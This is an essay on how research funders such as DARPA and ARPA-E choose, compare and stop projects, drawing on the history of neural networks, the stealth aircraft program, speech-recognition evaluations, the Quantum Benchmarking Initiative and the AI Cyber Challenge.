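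Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that the available computers determined when neural networks succeeded. She uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Most of the methods behind modern neural networks existed by 1989, including backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and which different researchers invented in 1963, 1976 and 1988. But training a network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors of the time handled instructions largely one after another, and networks with many layers overloaded them. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s, but there were too few customers to pay for improving them.

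In the 2000s, researchers began training networks on graphics processors, which were designed to draw video games and can do many simple calculations at once. Accuracy on a standard image-recognition test rose sharply in 2011 and 2012. Hooker notes that in 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

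Software also favoured symbolic AI, the rival approach. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to learn LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules but are awkward for neural networks. So when a funder in 1980 compared the two approaches, symbolic AI's better results came partly from better tools. This can still happen. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, could hold back alternatives that would do better on different chips. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies to Hooker that researchers can also influence hardware, by developing methods for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available.

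### What historians dispute

The dates don't fit well with the claim that one book, *Perceptrons* (1969), killed neural network research. A Lincoln Laboratory report puts the field's "wilderness years" between 1960 and 1980, so the trouble began nine years before the book. The report also lists researchers who carried on through those years, including Stephen Grossberg in the United States and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, whose layered network was a forerunner of the ones that succeeded in 2012. Bernard Widrow, who directed the study, was hardly neutral, since he had worked on neural networks since about 1960 and is on the list himself.

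The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, doubts that mathematics settled whether neural networks were worth pursuing. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) describes an "official" history in which neural networks had to be abandoned because progress was impossible. It attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI, which had its own leaders and funding system. Researchers at the time could and did interpret the evidence differently. Olazaran's earlier thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), adds that the losing side in such a dispute finds it harder and harder to return, because later work builds on the winners' assumptions. Minsky and Papert's theorem about single-layer networks is still correct, but researchers disagreed about how much it implied for networks with more layers.

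Whether DARPA was wrong to cut depends on what the money could have bought. Hooker herself says it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. A commenter on *the perceptron controversy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that making neural networks work twenty years earlier would probably have taken an unaffordable amount of silicon. If so, DARPA was right to refuse a large program in the 1970s. Cutting the small projects too is harder to defend. Backpropagation was invented three separate times, which suggests that a few steadily funded groups in touch with each other could have saved years, though nobody can prove it.

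A funder who drops an approach because of a known obstacle can record the obstacle and check on it every few years. For neural networks the obstacle was computing speed, which the Lincoln Laboratory panels measured. They found that the simulators of 1988 handled about ten million connections a second, compared with a billion in a fly's brain. They also forecast that new chips could reach about a trillion within five or six years, and that a balanced development program would face no major hardware bottleneck. But researchers had to wait until the 2000s for fast enough chips, which the video-game industry had paid for.

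## How a DARPA program manager starts, compares and cuts projects

At DARPA, the program manager decides what a project must show at each gate and by when, so whether a slow approach keeps its funding depends largely on her. She stays three to five years, then returns to a university, a company or another part of government. If she cuts an approach that needs ten years to work, she will have left long before anyone knows whether she was right.

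### From a pitch to a program

DARPA can hire managers outside the usual civil service rules, and its staff often approach people they have met through work. Joshua Elliott, a physicist who managed programs there from 2017 to 2023, had never taken a computer science class when a manager he had met once called to suggest he interview. In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, Elliott recalls suggesting that the manager might have the wrong Joshua Elliott.

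Candidates for program manager spend much of the interview pitching a program. Elliott pitched the use of AI in scientific modelling. He thinks nine in ten managers go on to run a changed version of their pitch or a different program. He tested his own idea in a couple of small pilots before he won approval for a full program. DARPA also uses seedlings to test ideas before a full program.

A new manager has to find a problem that matters to the armed forces and that researchers might soon be able to solve. Military liaison officers tell her what the forces need, and she brings scientists together to find out what they could build. From this she constructs a program whose technical goals are aggressive but achievable within a fixed time and budget, according to Cheney and Van Atta, in *DARPA's Process for Creating New Programs*. Her office director has to approve it, and then DARPA's director.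 To persuade them she should be able to answer a set of questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, drew up for judging proposals. In paraphrase, they ask:

- what the program is meant to achieve, in words free of jargon
- how people do this now, and where current methods fall short
- what is new about the approach, and why it should succeed
- who would care, and what would change if it worked
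- what the risks are
- what it will cost
- how long it will take
- which tests, halfway and at the end, will show whether it is working

The last question matters most for cutting, because the manager has to name her tests before she has chosen any teams.

At ARPA-E, designing a program and getting it approved can take 18 months of a manager's 36-month contract, Azoulay and colleagues report, and the projects typically run for three years. A manager who takes that long and doesn't stay on will leave about halfway through her projects, and someone else will judge them at the later gates. DARPA's longer terms make this less likely but don't rule it out.

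Managers don't always choose the problem. Cheney and Van Atta studied nine DARPA programs and found that the Pentagon, Congress or DARPA's director sometimes drove the choice. Several managers told them that their own program was not typical.

### Calls, technical areas and options

After approval, the manager publishes a call for proposals, often a broad agency announcement, which describes the problem and lets bidders propose solutions. She may divide the program into technical areas, each covering one part of the job. Elliott's program to build AI that could coach a small human team had one area for the AI and another for psychology and social science. In a third area, a single team built the test bed, a virtual game world, and ran the experiments.

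Teams compete within an area, so the manager can drop one of several rivals, but she can't close an area without leaving a hole in the program. The same is true of HARQ, DARPA's current program on combining different kinds of quantum hardware. *DARPA Advances HARQ With Performer Teams, Dual Workstreams for Hybrid Quantum Systems* (Smith, 2026) describes 19 teams from 15 organizations working for two years on two tracks. One track writes software that gives each part of a calculation to the hardware that suits it best, and the other builds the links between the machines, without which the software would be of little use.

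DARPA program managers don't have to send proposals to outside reviewers. A manager chooses which to fund, and her office's leaders approve the choices at a meeting. Some managers also put teams together. Robert Taylor did this for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. His team included the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, which he chose over Raytheon for the contract because he thought it was a better "cultural fit".

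DARPA writes its contracts so that it can stop funding a project. *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), a DARPA call for companies that want to build a useful quantum computer, reserves the agency's right to choose all, some, one or none of the proposals, to buy only part of a proposal, and to fund the work in stages with options for more. A pre-priced option is a real option written into a contract, giving the agency the right but not the obligation to buy the next stage at a price fixed in advance. Letting an option lapse is easier than cancelling a contract midway, because the program manager doesn't have to show that the team broke a promise.

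### Between the gates

Throughout its history, DARPA has required the teams it funds to report every quarter. Elliott's programs also had a kickoff meeting and then a meeting every six months, sometimes with 200 people in the room. He describes working-group calls five times a week and site visits where a manager spends a whole day reviewing one team's work. Once a year he briefed his office's leaders or DARPA's directors on each program.

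A manager who talks to her teams this often will usually know which ones are in trouble well before a formal review. She will also know the people, which may make it harder to stop their work. The work takes a lot of her time, and Elliott says he made the mistake of running too many programs at once and missed things as a result. He also says he learned too late how much of the job is managing people. DARPA had not asked for management experience when it hired him, and he says it often recruits academics, who tend to have none.

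### The stealth aircraft

Have Blue, the program that produced the first stealth aircraft, is a well-documented example of a DARPA down-select. By the early 1970s, American aircraft would have struggled to get through Soviet air defences. In 1974 a Pentagon official, Chuck Myers, proposed to DARPA a combat aircraft that radar could hardly detect. DARPA gave the job to Ken Perko, a newly recruited program manager, who asked aircraft makers for ideas.

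Most of them offered slight improvements, but DARPA wanted radar visibility to fall at least tenfold. It paid for small preliminary studies at Grumman, McDonnell-Douglas and Northrop, and then for formal studies at McDonnell-Douglas, Northrop and Hughes. DARPA had not invited Lockheed because nobody at the agency thought of it as a maker of tactical aircraft. Lockheed heard about the project and asked to take part without pay, and Heilmeier agreed.

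By the summer of 1975, only Lockheed and Northrop had credible designs. DARPA decided that only a full-scale flight would convince people, and in 1976 it chose Lockheed alone to build the aircraft. Cheney and Van Atta attribute the choice partly to the record of Lockheed's Skunk Works, the division that had built the SR-71 spy plane. So a team's reputation helped decide the cut even under Heilmeier, the director best known for tests and milestones. Lockheed would not have been in the contest if he had kept to the original list.

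Heilmeier also would not go ahead unless the Air Force backed the program, and the Air Force doubted that a stealthy attack aircraft would be worth the loss of performance. Senior officials won its support by promising that the money would not come out of existing Air Force programs, above all the one that became the F-16. After successful flights in 1977, the Pentagon moved the work directly into an Air Force program to build a combat aircraft, the F-117A. The first one arrived in 1981, and the Air Force had deployed 59 by 1990.

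DARPA calls handing a technology to somebody who will use it "transition". A good design can fail at this step because nobody wants to buy it. Elliott thinks DARPA benefits from belonging to the Defense Department, a customer "with very deep pockets", but he says a manager still needs to be willing to knock on a thousand doors.

### Betting on people, and on milestones

Have Blue dates from one of the periods when DARPA managed its projects most strictly. Azoulay and colleagues describe how DARPA alternated between stricter and looser management, drawing mainly on a 2010 study by Erica Fuchs, one of the paper's authors.

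In the 1960s, managers could accept unsolicited proposals and carry unspent money into the next year, and they tended to back people they believed in. Elliott's favourite example is Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute. In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated a computer mouse and word processing, then edited a document together with a colleague in another city whom the audience could see on the screen. According to Elliott, most computer scientists thought he was a lunatic, and some of what he showed took decades to become common. A requirement to find a military user within three years would probably have ended the project.

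The Vietnam War brought pressure for quicker military results, and Congress then required all military funding to have a direct and apparent link to a specific military function. Heilmeier's questions and reviews date from these years, so they reflected the law as well as his own taste. In the 1990s the agency again spent more on early research and trusted researchers more. Tony Tether, director from 2001 to 2008, reversed this. He wanted DARPA to "bridge the gap" between discoveries and military use, made more use of dated go/no-go milestones, and ended projects that missed them.

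Academic researchers complained that they lost funding under Tether. Their share of DARPA's money fell by half while the agency's total budget stayed about the same, according to Azoulay and colleagues, who cite Fuchs and two articles from 2005. This could have happened because Tether preferred later-stage work, which companies do more of, or because university groups couldn't meet his milestones. In the second case, they would have resembled the slow approaches that successive halving cuts first. We can't tell from the funding share which discoveries were lost.

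Fuchs mainly concluded, from interviews with managers and published records, that a DARPA manager steers a technology largely by connecting people. The manager brings together researchers who would not otherwise meet and has the teams present their work to each other every quarter. Fuchs calls this "embedded network governance". A 2015 study by Colatat gives some support for it. He found that MIT researchers with DARPA funding were more likely to form new collaborations than those with money from other agencies, though DARPA may simply pick people who like to collaborate. If Fuchs is right, a manager who stops a team also loses its contribution to everyone else's work, and a program can succeed even if its manager cuts very little.

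It is hard to say which style worked better, because both produced successes. ARPANET and Engelbart's work came from the freer 1960s, and stealth came from Heilmeier's years. Cheney and Van Atta warn that DARPA publicizes its successes more than its failures, and that they could not choose their nine cases at random. A proper comparison would require knowing how many projects each era started and what happened to the ones that received little attention.

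### How programs fail

Elliott told Statecraft that a high fraction of DARPA programs should fail, and that if none are failing, the agency is not taking enough risks. He also said that very few fail completely, because programs that miss their goal often advance a field in some other way. These statements are consistent only because "fail" means missing the goal in the first and producing nothing useful in the second. An agency that counts any useful by-product as a partial success will find few complete failures, even if it chooses its programs badly.

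He gave an example from his own work. Over four years, he had invested $10 million to $12 million in software that extracted causes and effects from written documents, using older language-processing methods and many purpose-built components. When large language models arrived, he replaced most of what his teams had built with one of these models, adapted to the task. On the first attempt, it did the job just as well, and in some cases much better.

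The teams had done nothing wrong and might have passed every milestone Elliott had set. A go/no-go milestone compares a project with its own plan, and work done elsewhere had made this plan out of date. A manager can guard against this by asking at each gate how well other techniques do the same job, as Feynman asked about neural networks. Elliott did notice and change course, which is better than most fixed plans would have allowed, but he still counts it as a technical failure because he had not seen how fast the field was moving.

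Elliott's other explanations for failure, which he credits to his friend Adam Russell, also concern the manager's judgement more than the teams' work. She may have misunderstood the problem, asked slightly the wrong question or started at the wrong time. Cutting teams will not fix these mistakes, because all the teams are answering the same question.

How often DARPA's managers stop a team is much less clear. Studies of the agency commonly mention its willingness to end projects that don't perform, but outsiders have had little data on how often it does so. Azoulay and colleagues know of only two academic researchers, Roland and Shiman, who ever received access to DARPA's internal archives, and the two wrote a history of one program. ARPA-E, an agency of the same kind, has let researchers use its project records, so there is much firmer evidence on how often it stops projects. One current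 DARPA program also publishes enough for outsiders to follow its cuts, at least roughly.

### The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Engineers make qubits in very different ways, using trapped single atoms or ions (electrically charged atoms), superconducting circuits, the spin of particles in silicon, or particles of light. Physicists expect quantum computers to solve some problems that ordinary computers can't, but nobody has built one that is worth its cost.

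DARPA started the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative in July 2024 to find out whether anyone can build one by 2033. It calls such a machine "utility-scale", meaning that the value of its computing exceeds its cost. Companies pass through three stages:

| Stage | What DARPA examines | Length | Most a company can receive | Active companies, 8 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the design is plausible | 6 months | $1 million | 2 |
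| B | The research plan, its risks and the prototypes needed to reduce them | about 12 months | $15 million | 7 |
| C | Whether the machine can be built as designed and will work as intended | about 36 months | $300 million | 6 |

In Stage A, a company receives up to $150,000 for a kickoff meeting, up to $500,000 after a design review in the fourth month, and up to $350,000 for a final report in the sixth. For each payment, it must deliver a report, which a government team examines and criticizes. DARPA sets no performance figures for this first gate. Government engineers begin to systematically test components and measure the performance of large prototypes in Stage C.

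Awards grow at each stage, which makes up for the weakness of the early evidence. DARPA (2025) announced nearly 20 entrants that April. If 18 of them had received the full $1 million, Stage A would have cost $18 million. The eleven companies in Stage B could receive $165 million between them, and the six now in Stage C could receive $1.8 billion. Each stage can therefore cost about ten times as much as the one before, whereas successive halving spends the same amount in every round.

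DARPA also pays at most half of what a company spends on developing its machine in any year of Stage C, so a company has to spend at least $600 million over the stage to collect the full $300 million. This favours companies that have already persuaded investors, and those may not have the best designs. It also means that a company can carry on without DARPA, so a wrong cut does less harm than it would to a university group with a single grant.

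DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025) lists eleven companies that had reached Stage B by 6 November 2025. It omits Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Rigetti Computing, Atlantic Quantum and Oxford Ionics, which Executive Gov names among the 15 original entrants. On 7 October 2026, DARPA moved four of the eleven into Stage C: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ. They joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had come through an earlier pilot program, according to Stanciuc's *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (2026).

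DARPA may still promote the other seven, whose year in Stage B is only now ending. In all, it has assessed more than 20 companies and lists 15 as active, so at least six have dropped off the list. Some of these may not have been cut, because DARPA removes a company from the list when it finishes a stage and puts it back only after signing the next contract, and a company can also withdraw. To reduce the gaps between contracts, DARPA plans to start negotiating the next stage before the current one ends, so that teams don't have to stop work.

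Companies can also join late. DARPA reopened Stage A to newcomers in March 2026 (*Quantum Benchmarking Initiative expands quest to separate hype from reality*, 2026), and the French company Quandela joined in May. DARPA says it wants to see every possible approach. Lockheed's late entry into the stealth contest is a good argument for this, because a list of entrants drawn up at the start will leave out whatever the agency hasn't heard of.

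The six companies in Stage C use six different kinds of qubit. Each of the seven in Stage B has an approach broadly similar to one of these. Quantinuum, for example, traps ions, as IonQ does. If DARPA stopped all seven, it would lose teams and some distinctive designs but no broad family of approaches.

This spread is the basis for DARPA's forecast that at least one company will more likely than not succeed by 2033. The agency argues that the obstacles differ from one technology and one company to the next. If the obstacles are independent, the forecast doesn't require much confidence in any single company. If six companies each had an 11 per cent chance of success, there would be a 50 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

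But DARPA's own call for proposals notes that, for most suggested uses, nobody has rigorously compared a quantum computer with the best ordinary computers. If the uses turn out to be worth little, no machine will be worth its cost, however well it works. If there is a one in four chance of that, each of the six would need about a 17 per cent chance of building a working machine, rather than 11, to keep the overall chance of success at 50 per cent.

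DARPA says the initiative is not a competition, and that several companies may pass, or one, or none. Microsoft will even supply Atom Computing with algorithm support and error-correcting codes, though both are in Stage C. In principle, every gate is therefore a go/no-go decision rather than a down-select, but in practice money limits how many companies can pass. DARPA says it will evaluate all viable approaches "for which there is available funding". IonQ says that its agreement, worth up to $300 million and running through 2029, depends on future appropriations after the first payment.

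If money ran short, DARPA would have to rank the companies, which would be difficult. Joe Altepeter, the program manager in 2025, explained why in TechTarget's *DARPA quantum computing benchmark test seeks 'utility scale'*. Ordinary computer chips differ in speed and size but are basically the same kind of thing, so engineers know what to measure. Each type of quantum computer needs its own measures, and few organizations have the expertise to judge them all. DARPA can check whether IBM and IonQ are each meeting their own plans, but it can't tell from that which company is closer to a useful machine.

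## Testing every competitor on the same task

A program manager can rank rival teams only if their scores are comparable. The battery manager had comparable scores at her last gate because all three units went on the same test bench. If each team had tested its own unit, one might have charged it slowly in a cool room and another quickly in a hot one, and both could truthfully have reported the same loss of capacity.

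So somebody other than the teams has to run the test, and run it the same way for all of them. The teams must not see the exact test beforehand, or they can build something that does well on it and badly on everything else. The test also has to resemble the job the funder wants done. Finally, the funder has to describe the target in enough detail before the work starts that nobody can argue later about whether a team reached it. DARPA neglected this in its first large speech program, and afterwards stayed out of large-scale speech research for eight years.

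### The speech targets of 1971

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, started the Speech Understanding Research program. He wanted a computer that could understand anyone speaking normally, without pausing between words, and using a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it. Roberts recalled that the committee's chairman, J. R. Pierce of Bell Laboratories, thought it impossible, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing.

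Roberts's advisers, who included the AI pioneer Allen Newell, proposed an easier task, with 1,000 words on one restricted subject spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more. The main contracts went to Carnegie Mellon University, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the System Development Corporation (SDC) and Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN).

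When the program ended in September 1976, four systems had results that could be compared with the targets. Carnegie Mellon had built two of them, Harpy and Hearsay-II. BBN had built HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), and SDC had built the fourth. SRI had run its system only with the sound-processing part simulated. The figures below come from *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, a paper by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, who built Hearsay-II.

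| | Target | Harpy | Hearsay-II | HWIM | SDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sentences | none stated | 184 | 22 | 124 | 54 |
| Speakers | "many" | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 | 1,011 | 1,011 | 1,097 | 1,000 |
| Average number of possible next words | none stated | 33 | 33 or 46 | 196 | 105 |
| Sentences misunderstood | under 10% | 5% | 9% or 26% | 56% | 76% |
| Million computer instructions per second of speech | about 300 | 28 | 85 | 500 | 92 |

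Each system had a grammar, a set of rules about which words could follow those already spoken. Choosing among 33 possible next words is much easier than choosing among 196. When Hearsay-II's builders loosened its grammar from 33 possible next words to 46, its error rate rose from 9 to 26 per cent. The targets required a "constraining task" but gave no figure for how constraining, so each team could set its own difficulty. BBN's task was about six times as open as Harpy's, and HWIM got more than half its sentences wrong. These figures don't show how well HWIM would have done on Harpy's task.

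The number of test sentences matters too. Hearsay-II's 9 per cent error rate came from two mistakes in 22 sentences, and a third would have put it over the limit. The result also depended on the definition of a mistake, because the targets counted a sentence as correct if the system got its meaning right. A few months later, a slightly improved Hearsay-II still got the meaning wrong in 9 per cent of its sentences, but it got at least one word wrong in 19 per cent.

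According to Erman and colleagues, only Harpy and Hearsay-II were directly comparable, because they ran on the same tasks with the same test data. Harpy was more accurate and needed a third as much computing. Its builders had designed it to search with little computing, so it could follow doubtful interpretations of a sentence for longer. Hearsay-II had to discard them sooner and so more often discarded the right one, as a funder may do by cutting research approaches too early.

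Erman and colleagues also say that Harpy's builders had settled its design earlier and tuned it much more. Hearsay-II's final set of components dated from August 1976, a month before the deadline. Erman and colleagues had an obvious interest in this explanation, but it is plausible, and it applies to any gate with a fixed date, because the test partly measures how finished each system is.

### Why DARPA refused the second five years

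Harpy had met the targets and beaten some easily, yet DARPA ended the program without the follow-on Roberts had planned. He and his advisers had not worked out the details of the testing at the start, and in 1976 researchers disputed how DARPA had handled it. Some people, including research managers at DARPA, concluded the program had failed.

J. C. R. Licklider, who had earlier run the same DARPA office and had sat on the advisory board, thought instead that the program had met its main objectives but had not produced a "conspicuously good demonstrable device". If he was right, a better test would not have saved the program, because DARPA wanted something people could use and the targets described a laboratory system. Others blamed the targets for being too short-term for such a young field. The National Research Council reports all these views without choosing between them.

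The decision did less damage than it might have, because companies continued the research. Carnegie Mellon's part of the program had also produced Dragon, a system built by a doctoral student named James Baker. Most speech researchers were trying to give computers knowledge of grammar and of what a speaker was likely to mean. Baker and his wife Janet used only statistics, such as the probability that one word would follow another. Harpy grew out of a systematic comparison of Dragon with an earlier version of Hearsay, according to the abstract of *The Harpy speech recognition system*. The Bakers left for IBM in 1975 and founded their own company in 1982. In 1997 it launched a program that could transcribe continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

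DARPA also paid for a study of the achievements and failures of the program it had stopped. An official at the Office of Naval Research persuaded Robert Kahn, a later head of DARPA's computing office, to fund it. The reports came out in 1979 and 1980.

### The standards bureau keeps score

DARPA resumed large-scale funding of speech recognition in 1984 under Charles Wayne, the program manager behind the return, who built his program around evaluation. According to Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, no other sort of program could have won funding in America at the time. In an earlier tribute to Wayne, Kenneth Church, a language researcher who lived through the period, blames the lack of funding on Pierce, who had accused the field of glamour and deceit, and calls evaluation a "glamour-and-deceit-proof" idea (Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*). Pierce can't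 be the whole explanation, since Roberts started his program two years after Pierce's best-known attack on speech research. But a sponsor who remembered the argument of 1976 would have had good reason to want an independent score.

This time DARPA's managers and the researchers agreed on the evaluation methods beforehand. The National Bureau of Standards, later renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took charge of the scoring. Under the arrangement that developed, described in *Evaluation of Text and Speech Systems* (2007), the Linguistic Data Consortium distributed recordings to every team, and NIST designed and ran the tests and analysed the results. Teams trained their systems on these recordings and ran them on new ones about once a year. Researchers call this the common task method.

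For dictation, the usual score is the word error rate. The scorer lines up the computer's transcript with a correct one and counts the words that the computer got wrong (S), left out (D) and added (I). If the correct transcript has N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

If someone says "what is the fare to Boston" and the computer writes "what is fare to Austin", it has left out one word and got one wrong, so its error rate is 2/6, or 33 per cent. This count needs a rule, because a scorer could treat "Austin" as one wrong word or as a missing word plus an added one. NIST's software gave a wrong word a penalty of 4 and a missing or added word a penalty of 3, then chose the alignment with the lowest total. It therefore counted "Austin" as one wrong word, for a penalty of 4 instead of 6. Applying the same rule to every competitor matters more than which rule NIST picked.

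Error rates from different years are hard to compare because the organizers moved to a harder task when systems became good at the old one. Progress is easier to see in the tasks. In 1976, Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and needed rules specifying which words could follow which. Twenty years later, tests on business news set no limit on vocabulary, and systems often had vocabularies of more than 65,000 words. In 1998, NIST tested systems on three hours of broadcast news, and one task also required them to identify names.

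Statistical methods close to the Bakers' won. Their central tool was the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as produced by a sequence of states that the listener can't observe, each standing for a small piece of a word. Engineers use recordings to estimate how often one state follows another and which sounds each state produces. The computer then looks for the words most likely to have produced the sounds it received. IBM's researchers added statistics about which words tend to follow each other. One account of Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s describes this approach as far out of step with the AI research around it, and the National Research Council cites the approach's success as a reason to fund competing approaches from outside the mainstream.

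The tests also attracted groups that DARPA was not funding, including AT&T, Cambridge University and LIMSI, a French laboratory, so DARPA could compare their approaches with those of its own contractors. Because everyone saw which systems did best, other teams quickly adopted the winning techniques, and companies put them into products. A team that lost one year could use the winner's method the next, which let DARPA drop weaker approaches without having to drop the teams that had used them.

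It is unclear how much of the progress came from the arrangement. Computers became much faster over the same years, and the shared recordings would have helped even without a contest. No comparable group of speech researchers worked without common tests.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran another common-task contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, with ARPA-H, its newer counterpart for health research. Teams built systems that find and repair software security flaws without human help. Of the 42 entrants, the seven that did best in an August 2024 semifinal each won $2 million and a place in the final (DARPA, 2024).

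The final lasted about 143 hours. Each system worked alone on 53 projects, 48 of which counted, drawn from widely used open-source software. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on commercial language models. Apart from access to those models, the organizers allowed only the internet access a team needed to build its system, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025). The organizers wrote most of the flaws themselves so that they could not have appeared in the language models' training data. These details of the test and the scores below come from *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest by some of its organizers and members of three finalist teams, including the winner.

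The organizers set the points according to how much of a software developer's time each result would save or waste:

- proving that a flaw existed earned up to 2 points
- repairing it without breaking the software earned up to 6
- judging correctly whether a warning about a possible flaw was real earned up to 1
- linking the results about one flaw into a single report earned up to 7, or lost up to 7 if the links were wrong.

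Most results earned less the later they were submitted, falling to half their full value at the deadline. The organizers then reduced a team's total on each project if too many of its submissions were wrong. A team with 90 per cent correct lost almost nothing, one with 50 per cent lost 6 per cent and one with 40 per cent lost 13 per cent. These figures fit a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of correct submissions. Teams could therefore submit some guesses with little penalty, but not many.

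| Finalist | Final score | Points lost for inaccuracy | Prize in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | $3 million |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | $1.5 million |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 13.5 | none |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 0.1 | none |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 | none |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | none |

The organizers told CyberScoop that the finalists together found 77 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 61 per cent, in 45 minutes on average. They had found 37 per cent at the semifinal, according to MeriTalk. Some of that gain is probably due to the final's substantially different format and to a year's improvement in language models.

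One change corrected a scoring mistake. In the semifinal, a team could earn points for a repair only if it had itself proved that the flaw existed, which disadvantaged teams that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, the organizers checked repairs against the proofs from all the teams. By then they had already cut 35 of the 42 entrants under the old rule. If one of those had the best repair method, the test led the organizers to cut a team they should have kept.

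The final scores are also a weak guide to whose methods were best. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences to whether a system kept running. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but stopped scoring after the third and fourth of the seven phases, respectively, probably because one very large project filled their disks. Lacrosse's central computer ran out of memory and never recovered. The researchers could not tell from the records whether a low score meant poor methods or a crash. They also ran standard tools on the same flaws in a laboratory and found 34 of 63. They conclude that a system applying such tools reliably would have finished in the top three.

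That is a fair result if DARPA wanted a tool that works, since a security system that fills its own disk is unreliable. It is less useful to a funder deciding which approach to develop further, because a crash is usually easy to fix, while a method that can't find a certain kind of flaw may need years of research.

### What a shared test leaves out

Teams that compete on a score learn the scoring rules. Trail of Bits, the runner-up in the cyber challenge, wrote in *AIxCC finals* (2025) that a team's appetite for risk and grasp of the rules was likely the most critical factor in the ranking. Theori earned more points than Trail of Bits before the deduction for inaccuracy but finished 8.7 points behind after it, which cost Theori $1.5 million. The penalty had a sound purpose, because wrong repairs waste developers' time, but a slightly smaller one would have put Theori ahead without any change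 in either team's technology.

A common test also encourages teams to use similar methods. The National Research Council notes that DARPA's speech evaluations may have narrowed the range of approaches, and that critics saw them as a sign of DARPA's retreat from basic research. In the cyber challenge, about 94 per cent of the spending on language models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Two teams adapted open-source models to the task, but only one used them in the final, because paying for a leading commercial model was cheaper and more predictable. Each team's choice was sensible, but as a result the teams largely shared the weaknesses of the same few models.

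Tests also miss things that matter to users. Zhang and colleagues had two AI tools write repairs for the planted flaws and asked experts to read the ones that passed every automatic check. The experts found that 38 per cent of one tool's repairs and 46 per cent of the other's were wrong. Some stopped the software from crashing without removing the cause, and one made an image program show the wrong colours at the edges. Speech systems have also typically had error rates two to four times higher outside the laboratory than in formal evaluations.

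A test can also miss an idea's value beyond the task. Harpy beat Hearsay-II in 1976 on both accuracy and speed, so a manager who kept only the best scorer would have stopped work on Hearsay-II. But Hearsay-II was organized as a set of independent programs that posted partial answers on a shared "blackboard" and improved on each other's. Other researchers adopted this design for analysing proteins and interpreting images, and the National Research Council counts it as a significant advance in AI.

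## What the records show about stopping and expanding projects

A manager can see from a shared test which team is ahead, but she still has to stop the others. ARPA-E's internal files on proposals, quarterly reviews and results show how often its managers do so. Goldstein and Kearney studied these files as consultants to the National Academies' 2017 assessment. By the end of 2015 the agency had started 471 projects, with an average award of $2.3 million and planned lengths of six months to four years.

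### Turning a goal into milestones

The $100 battery target in the imaginary program came from GRIDS (Grid-Scale Rampable Intermittent Dispatchable Storage), which ARPA-E created in 2010. Azoulay and colleagues report that the figure has since become the storage industry's cost benchmark.

A cost target works well because a manager can break it into parts that a laboratory can measure. If the target is $100 per kilowatt-hour, a flow battery that stores 500 kilowatt-hours can cost at most $50,000, including installation. If tanks, pumps and electronics take $30,000, the team has $20,000 left for the liquid and the cells. After nine months the manager can check whether a litre of the liquid holds as much charge as that budget assumes. If it holds 10 per cent less, she knows roughly how far the team has to go and can decide whether three more months are likely to be enough.

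ARPA-E set similar targets for electric car batteries in the same year. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) gives them as more than 200 watt-hours per kilogram and a cost of $250 per kilowatt-hour or less, compared with the $800 to $1,200 typical of lithium-ion systems at the time.

A cost target has weaknesses too. At the start it is only a projection, and the team chooses many of the assumptions behind it, such as how many units a factory will make. The GRIDS figure also leaves out how long the battery lasts. Changes outside the program can also make a target less relevant. ARPA-E put many of its early grants into solar panels and lithium-ion batteries, which have since become far cheaper thanks to Chinese manufacturing. Mother Jones' *Here's one federal clean power program Trump hasn't destroyed yet* (2026) reports that the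 National Academies' second review of ARPA-E found the agency no longer needs to focus on them.

### Green, yellow and red

Each quarter, ARPA-E's program managers rate every project's technical progress, cost, schedule and overall performance. Green means on track. Yellow means that the team has missed milestones but can recover. Red means that it has missed a go/no-go milestone and may not recover. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of the 2017 assessment, tells how often managers gave each overall rating: green in 55 per cent of quarters, yellow in 38 per cent and red in 7 per cent. The chapter also follows projects from one quarter to the next:

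| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

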